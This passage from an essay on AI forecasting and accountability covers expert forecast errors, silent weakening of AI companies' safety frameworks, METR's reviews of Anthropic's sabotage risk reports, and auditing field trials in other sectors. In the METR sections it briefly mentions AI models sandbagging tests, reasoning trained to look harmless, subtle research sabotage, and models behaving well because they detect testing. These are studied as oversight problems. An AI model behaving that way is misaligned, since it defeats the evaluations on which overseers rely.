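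A forum user found an error in how a report presented expert forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave the first results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. One question asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) pointed out that the report presented these percentages as the probability of each outcome. The two are different, because someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that progress will be rapid.

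The institute then revised both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, so one reader's check led to corrected figures for everyone who relied on them. The institute responded in the way Karnofsky looks for.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Most expert forecasts in recent years have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI questions, including that one, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes and the superforecasters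 9.7%.

LEAP's experts made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). A reader noted that 33% was only 5 problems out of 15, and that the earlier leading models had solved one each but three different problems between them. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

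The panel's next miss came more quickly. In April and May 2026 it forecast how long a programming task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) acknowledges that on May 8, before the survey had closed, the outside evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

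In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The comparison is informal, because Todd chose which forecasts to include.

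Forecasters close to the AI risk community did better on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding test but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it came to $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. One such miss proves little, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but this was one of the few questions directly about danger.

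### How far experts disagree

The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates than LEAP's experts do, but the two groups are forecasting different things. The table compares LEAP's 2026 median with Kokotajlo's forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Median LEAP expert | Daniel Kokotajlo |
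| Median date | 2050 | Mid-2028 |
| Milestone | Most LEAP panellists agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | "Automated coder": an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Standard | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Software engineering only |
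| Condition | It happens before 2100 | AI develops as fast as is technically feasible |

The median expert puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 and passes 50% only around 2057. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, which also makes his date look earlier than it would in an ordinary forecast. The AI Futures Project adopted this assumption explicitly only in its later update, after finding that its forecasters had been unclear about whether they were making it.

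A real disagreement remains after these adjustments. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Allowing for the automation of hardware research, he thinks it quite unlikely that AI would then take more than five years to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Together, these estimates imply roughly an even chance of such a system by 2035, while LEAP's median expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

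The same people can give very different dates when the question changes. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports a December 2024 survey of AI researchers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. About 10% of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

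A median can also hide how much members of a group disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement among LEAP's experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

Opinions about danger differ even more. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Discussion doesn't seem to close such gaps. In the 2022 tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

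### What a track record can tell a layperson

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best guide to rival experts. They are fairly useful for judging forecasts of the speed of AI progress. A layperson who knows that LEAP's experts have repeatedly predicted slower gains in test scores than occurred can reasonably expect the next gains to come sooner than the experts predict. She should be more careful about expecting AGI sooner than they do, because an AI that does well on tests may still be unable to do most people's jobs.

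Forecasters' track records have so far been almost no help in judging whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, people who thought long-term risks were high had been about as accurate on the resolved questions as people who thought they were low. Epoch AI likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later.

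The sceptics' 0.12% might come from a 60% chance of very powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. If rapid progress convinced them that powerful AI was certain, their estimate would rise only to 0.2%. The worried group's 20% might come from an 80% chance of powerful AI and a 25% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. With these numbers, nearly all the disagreement would be about whether people could control such a system, which mathematics and coding scores cannot settle. Forecasts of how often safeguards fail, or how often AI systems act against instructions, would be more relevant but still not conclusive.

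The experts' successes are also easy to overcount. In the tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. Because all four results reflect the same improvement in AI systems, they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests, which would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

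Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events much nearer than 2100, which is about 27,000 days away. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

People may soon defer to AI systems on these questions too. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how well they do on other kinds of question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. A government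 that wants to know how much a mandatory safety test would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is asking a conditional question, and it has to decide before anyone can check the forecasts.

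## Records of how much checking AI companies receive

Documents are better evidence than polls of how much checking AI companies receive, because polls show only that people want someone to do it. Companies publish safety policies and later revise them, and a few let outsiders review their arguments before publication. A researcher can count what changed, what the reviewers asked and what they had to leave out.

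### Changes the companies did not announce

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite its framework when it likes, and anyone who relies on a promise in it needs to check whether the promise is still there.

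In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much the companies tell readers about these changes. For twelve developers, Zhu collected every public version of their frameworks that could be found, along with the changelog or announcement for each revision. Seven of the companies had revised their frameworks. Across twelve of these revisions, Zhu matched 710 commitments in the old versions to their counterparts in the new ones.

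A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" therefore counted, and rewording a sentence at the same strength did not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the revisions came with such an account:

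| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Pointed to the commitment or its general type, but not to how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Under a strict definition, 64% of material changes were silent, compared with 30% under a lenient one. The other four revisions, all by xAI, contained another 88 material changes, and xAI published no account of any of the four.

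OpenAI's 2023 framework committed the company to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the difference. Microsoft doubled the maximum time between its discussions of how to improve its framework, from six months to twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". Meta, by contrast, stated openly that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

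Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding them lowers the share only to 70%. These figures leave out 173 new commitments, a third of which came from a single revision by Meta. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, those 230 changes make up 48% of all material changes.

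On the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of the gap comes from vague descriptions, which companies gave for 37% of weakenings but only 22% of strengthenings. They left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether. Zhu doesn't infer that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be most enthusiastic about the new measures.

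Zhu was the only human who judged whether announcements were clear or vague. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks. When two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on how companies had announced changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. An earlier round of coding had put the silent share at 67% on the strict definition and 53% on the lenient one. It is therefore fairly certain that companies fail to announce most changes clearly, but much less certain what share they don't announce at all. There is no similar figure for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

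### Who had noticed

Anyone could have found most of these changes by comparing two public documents. Zhu mentions only two earlier efforts that came close to a systematic comparison. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and listed the changes for the two companies that had revised theirs in the meantime. Anthropic published the first framework in Zhu's collection in September 2023, so about three years passed before anyone measured the changes systematically.

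Comparing versions is also difficult. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. In nine cases, a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. In one of these replacements, Meta changed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can see that document's list of changes but can't verify it.

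Scorecards spare people this work but have a related weakness, because they describe what a company discloses or promises at one moment. This applies to the scores of Stelling and colleagues and to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Zhu reports that the index found disclosure improved at first and then declined. A company can earn points for a promise and drop it the following month, and people will go on quoting the old score. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score it again after each revision. Even an up-to-date score for a promise is not evidence that the company keeps it.

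Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. Neither the law nor the code requires a list of every changed commitment. The strict silent share was 60% in the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% in the five after. These eight revisions give no sign that the law has helped, but they are too few to judge it.

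Zhu therefore proposes that companies should have to list each material change and its direction. Longer explanations don't seem to be a substitute for such a list. Anthropic's roughly 14,000-word account of its largest revision, in February 2026, explained at length why the company was giving up its unilateral commitments to pause, but did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For five other revisions, Anthropic published a marked-up copy that showed every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history published with it left two unclear or unmentioned.

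The AI Office already receives both the old and the new versions from companies that sign the code, so it could compare them itself. This police patrol would take little work and wouldn't depend on a nonprofit happening to look.

### What a review involves

Comparing versions shows what a company promises, but not whether its evidence supports its claims about a model. Checking that requires someone to question the company. METR has done this several times for Anthropic and has published unusually detailed accounts of the process.

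METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from its tests and some internal evidence about what the models could do. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to the safety thresholds, and that the model had never seemed to do badly in tests on purpose.

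Anthropic's models write out their reasoning before they respond, and people can read it to look for bad intentions. This works less well if training has rewarded a model for reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic at first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. A request from METR for details was enough to make Anthropic investigate further. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

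METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview offers weak reassurance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had increased its computing between models.

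Two more reviews followed, both by METR. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the same model, or a weaker one, could cause a catastrophe by automating research.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first materials to final draft or review | About 10 weeks | 3 weeks | About 7 weeks |
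| Change in METR's objections | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor removed | 1 significant and 1 minor removed, in expectation of corrections |
| Did METR accept that the risk was very low? | Yes | Yes, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incidents | Yes, but only because of evidence from outside the report |

The review of automated research shows what an outsider can find with access to private information. Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could. But the lowest answer they could choose was a chance of less than 50%, so the result would have looked the same if all of them had put the chance at 40%.

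Five employees had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them individually. METR saw no reason to think that this had put strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The public could not have found this mistake by reading the report. METR considered it a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

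The public version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 omitted five passages. Anthropic said it made such omissions where the text would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR read all five passages and agreed that publishing them would not significantly improve people's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers should have been in the report. The public cannot check the omitted material and has to trust METR about it, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

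METR (2026) published its reviews of both the first draft and the revised report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see which objections disappeared. Zhu wants the companies to do much the same. But the number of objections removed is only a rough measure of what a review achieves. A company can remove an objection to an unsupported sentence by finding support for the sentence or by deleting it, and neither change makes the model safer.

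In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of its coding tool, instead of 10%. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI fully implemented 8 of them, including 5 of the 6 that METR considered most urgent. It did not fully implement the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for rating a model as high-risk. OpenAI had thresholds but did not tell METR what they were, so METR could check the measurements but not the thresholds themselves.

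### The terms evaluators accept

In Bovens's terms, an evaluator can serve as a forum only if it is free to pass judgement. METR's freedom was limited in both of its 2026 reviews, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove sensitive information. Anthropic did not use the veto. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

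For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and each company decided which of its private information METR could publish. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

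But a company could withdraw without anyone being told, until it approved the release of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned such removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Anthropic could therefore have blocked the earlier reviews, though it could not have hidden that they existed. A company in the joint report could have left without readers learning that it had taken part, but the rest of the report could still have been published. An evaluator would avoid both problems if it could announce every participant at the start and publish without their approval, though fewer companies might agree to take part.

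METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still judged that its conclusions stood, but said that future assessments should have clearer rules on disclosure. A reader commented below the announcement that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it has also helped AI companies to develop their safety policies, so it may later judge a company against a policy it helped to shape.

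Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can do with what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that bars staff from commenting on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved may know which company they are working with, and they use a codename. These rules are probably a condition of getting access, but they also mean that some of the best-informed outsiders can't decide on their own to warn others about problems they find.

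### How many people are checking

METR's accounts of the three Anthropic reviews give dates but not working hours or costs, and describe the initial reviewers only as a small team. If five people had worked full-time throughout all three reviews, the total would be about 100 person-weeks, or roughly two people working for a year. The true figure may well be lower, since the reviewers probably spent much of the time waiting for replies.

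There seems to be no public record of how many hours evaluators and institutes put into checking each company's claims, which one would need to compare that effort with what companies spend. An evaluator's total budget would be a poor substitute because it also covers other work. METR also researches how to measure AI's abilities and advises companies on policy, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute help to run the *International AI Safety Report* as well as testing models.

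There also seems to be no count of how many people read a safety document closely. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it published a 244-page description of the model's tests and a 59-page report on its risks. Reading both at two minutes a page would take about ten hours. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) summarised all 303 pages in 21 minutes. Far more people probably heard such summaries than read the originals.

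A few other outsiders have read these reports and written about them. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls the 2025 report "long and dry" and expresses the hope that more people working on AI safety will get into the habit of reading such reports and stating whether they agree. Its list of risks comes directly from METR's review, so the summary is not a fully independent reading. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews a later report from August 2026 in detail.

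An error is more likely to be found when more people read independently, because each may notice something different. If a careful reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular error, the chance that at least one reader spots it is 40% with ten readers working separately and 92% with fifty. If all fifty read the same summary instead, the chance is only the 5% that the person who wrote it spotted the error. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the public had almost no chance of spotting errors like the miscounted survey answer.

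Readers may also miss corrections. Anthropic added a changelog to its report on Mythos, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), three days after publishing it. One entry clarified that people had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors the model. Anyone who read the report before the correction, or heard a summary from someone who had, could easily have been too confident in that system.

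Companies could help by publishing how many outsiders downloaded a report, how many sent questions and how many errors they found. Download counts would overstate how many people read the report carefully, but ten substantive questions from ten unconnected people would be good evidence that somebody was checking it.

### Failures that leave no record

All of these records share a selection problem, because they count only the failures that someone detected. If reviewers find few mistakes at a company, the company may have made few, or the reviewers may have checked very little. Zhu could count silent changes because both versions of the text survived, but no such text exists for a test that a company decided not to run.

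Ranking companies by their known mistakes can therefore make the most open ones look worse than those that disclose little. Anthropic has a long public list of flaws in its arguments because it invited METR to find them. xAI has no silent revision rate because it published no accounts that Zhu could compare with the changes.

The public record is also misleading when unfavourable reviews are suppressed. Suppose 100 companies invite a review, 20 of them have unsound safety arguments, and the reviewers catch half of those. If the ten companies that fail then withdraw without disclosing the result, the public sees 90 favourable reviews, ten of them mistaken. The public would also see only favourable reviews if every company's argument were sound, or if the reviewers had missed every flaw. METR's agreement with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews is easier to interpret, because METR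 also published its objections and stated where it relied on outside evidence.

Some of that outside evidence has the same problem. METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had used it for weeks without major incidents. This is good evidence about harms that people would notice and report, but much weaker evidence about subtle sabotage of a company's research, which might look like an ordinary mistake. Tests before release could also miss dangerous capabilities because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Similarly, METR's main objection to Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 was that the model might have behaved well partly because it could tell that someone was testing it.

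Two teams can estimate how many errors they both missed by reviewing the same document separately and comparing their lists, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total near 30. Together the teams found 25, so about 5 remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, and it fails if the teams share notes. In 2025 Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR examined the same report in parallel, but METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it began, so the overlap between their lists can't be used to estimate how much both missed.

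## Field trials of auditors and citizen monitors in other sectors

Published reviews and policies show how much checking AI companies receive, but not what would change if somebody else chose or paid the evaluators. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign companies or evaluators to different rules and compare the results. Nobody appears to have done this for AI, but economists have done it with pollution auditors in India and village road builders in Indonesia. There is also a very large study of factory inspections, although it did not use random assignment.

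### Auditors whom the plant chooses and pays

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors had a reason not to report violations, because they risked losing a client if they did. The state's pollution regulator recognised the problem and in 2009 looked for researchers to help reform the system.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with auditors of polluting firms. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Careless but honest auditors would have made errors in both directions, so the clustering just under the limit suggests that auditors decided on a pass first and then chose a number to fit it.

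For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' position in several ways at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool instead of letting each plant pay its own.
- They had some measurements repeated, to see whether the auditors' readings were accurate.
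- Later, they also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials of social policies, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, and that the plants cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. The drop in emissions is the more important result, because the reform changed only the auditors' incentives and the plants still responded. Presumably they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. If nobody who receives an AI evaluator's report can penalise the company, better incentives for the evaluator may make the report more accurate without making the company more careful.

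The trial shows that the changes worked as a package, but not which of them were responsible. The repeat measurements might have been enough, since an auditor who expects somebody to check his readings has a reason to be honest whoever pays him. Or the random assignment might have caused most of the improvement, because an auditor whom the plant can't rehire gains little by pleasing it. The bonus came later than the other changes, so comparing readings from before and after it hints at its effect, but other things may have changed in the meantime.

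For AI this is a practical problem, because some parts of the package would be much easier to copy than others. Governments or foundations could set up a common fund for evaluators fairly quickly. Random assignment would require a pool of evaluators who could all do the job, and repeat measurements would require companies to give a second team access.

### Promising every village an audit

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested official audits and citizen monitoring in the same experiment, assigning them independently to separate their effects. He studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to use public money to surface a dirt road. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the village government's usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Team members could steal by arranging inflated receipts with a supplier,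 or by billing the project for days that villagers had worked unpaid.

A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

He also needed to know how much money had gone missing, without relying on the builders or the auditors. After the villages finished their roads, his engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Builders lose some material even when nobody steals, so the engineers also built four short test roads from measured quantities to estimate normal losses.

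In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken's estimates of the effect range from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and on whether he counts extras such as culverts, and he settles on about eight. The fall was no larger in villages that auditors had also visited during construction than in those they visited only after his engineers had measured the road. So theft probably fell because people expected an audit, rather than because of anything the auditors corrected.

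Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when the Javanese builders were certain to be audited, whereas a company in the inspection game complies if it is certain to be inspected. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of the faults were procedural. For example, half of the villages had not kept their daily spending ledger properly, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare, so even a certain audit brought only a small chance of formal punishment.

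Voters could punish officials more easily than courts could. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%. If that is right, the audits worked better because the auditors announced their findings to people who could remove the person responsible. An evaluator who reports confidentially to an AI company lacks that advantage.

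The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who was hired. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones, a large difference when only 30% of households had such work. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, rather than officials expecting relatives to work harder, because people with many social ties, who might also be reliable workers, gained no such advantage from the audits. An AI company that knows which risks an evaluator will test for could similarly put less effort into the others.

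The audits were still worth the money, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suspects, but didn't test, that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for less money. That would fit the inspection game, where a fixed audit rate well below 100% can be enough.

### Asking the villagers to watch

The people who would use the road had more at stake in it than the government's auditors did. The building team had to account for its spending at three public meetings before it could receive more money or take part in the programme again. But usually only 30 to 50 of the village's roughly 2,500 adults came, and most of them belonged to the village elite. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one.

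In a third of the villages, chosen at random, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations handed out before each meeting. In another third, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, and across both groups the number of people from outside the elite rose from 16 to 29. Corruption came up slightly more often in the meetings. Only the comment forms made serious action on a problem more likely, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, and only by 1.5 percentage points. Missing spending fell by between 1.5 and 3 percentage points overall, which could easily be due to chance.

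The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce missing materials. Total theft hardly changed, because materials made up 68% of spending on the roads and unskilled labour only 20%.

Olken thinks the difference is due to free riding. A worker who discovers that the team has billed for his unpaid days can demand the money, but a villager who proves that gravel is missing gets only a slightly better road, which she shares with everyone else. On Olken's figures, each dollar of stolen materials costs the village about $3.41 in lost use of the road. If $1,000 of gravel disappears in a village of 2,500 adults, each adult loses about $1.36, which gives them little reason to spend an evening on the matter and quarrel with the village head.

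Olken has two pieces of evidence against another possible explanation, that villagers found wages easier to check than gravel. First, villagers' suspicions of corruption matched overpricing of materials to some extent but had almost nothing to do with missing wages, so villagers don't seem to have known more about wages. Second, the invitations reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from outside the village and so couldn't attend, though he calls this result speculative. The effect on wages was also smaller, and could be due to chance, under a statistical method that gives less weight to extreme villages. Free riding is still the most likely explanation, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

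If that is right, inviting the public to scrutinise AI companies should work best where individuals can recover something they are owed. Customers who have been overcharged, or artists whose work a company has used without permission, are in a similar position to the unpaid workers. Careless testing for weapons risks is more like the missing gravel, because exposing it would not recover anything owed to a particular person.

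The comment forms worked only when village officials did not help distribute them. Some villages sent the forms home with schoolchildren, while others relied on neighbourhood heads, who were linked to the village government. Missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed the forms, about as much as with a guaranteed audit, though some of these estimates could be due to chance. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. Comments collected through the heads were also more favourable, even though more money was missing in those villages, probably because the heads gave the forms to people they expected to be satisfied. An evaluator seeking comments from an AI company's staff would run the same risk if managers chose who took part.

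### Inspecting factories for distant buyers

A clothing brand that buys from an overseas factory usually hires a private auditing firm to check working conditions there. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected international labor standard. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

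Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what makes such auditors report more or fewer problems. One of the world's largest auditing companies gave them its records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety.

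Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with each other, because comparing different factories would have been misleading if worse ones attracted different auditors, as they may. They also adjusted for the year and for how many audits the factory had already had.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
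| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |

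Teams with a longer-serving member also recorded more violations, but each extra year of service added fewer than the one before. Experience may teach auditors where to look but also make them more willing to ignore small faults.

In these audits, training in specific skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, was a better guide than a graduate degree, the kind of credential Goldman's novice might look at. That training is much less visible than a degree, so a buyer would have to ask the auditing firm about it.

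These results are weaker evidence than the two experiments. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that strict auditors went to bad factories, but the assignment wasn't random. Olken's engineers independently measured the roads, but nobody did the same for conditions in the factories. A team that records more violations may therefore be more thorough, or it may report trivial faults that another team would sensibly ignore. The finding that payment by the factory leads to leniency is easier to believe, because the Gujarat trial found a similar bias by comparing auditors' readings with independent measurements.

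The effect of payment is much smaller in the supply chains than in Gujarat. Audits that the factory or its agent paid for recorded about 8% fewer violations, while the Gujarat reform cut false readings by 80%. However, the two figures measure different things, and the Gujarat reform changed more than payment. Control over the audits may matter as much. Plants in Gujarat chose their auditors as well as paying them, whereas in the supply chains the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory has little power to reward leniency if it can't refuse the audit or pick the auditor, even when it pays. If that explains the smaller effect, requiring AI companies to pay for evaluations would do limited harm as long as somebody else selected the evaluators. Neither study tests this directly.

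The buyers only partly monitored their own delegates. In interviews, their managers said they chose an auditing firm with great care but then mostly let the firm decide whom to send. Clients could influence this choice, but very few tried. Managers at auditing firms gave little thought to the characteristics in the table. Several said that sending the same auditor again saves time, and therefore money, because the auditor already knows the factory and its staff.

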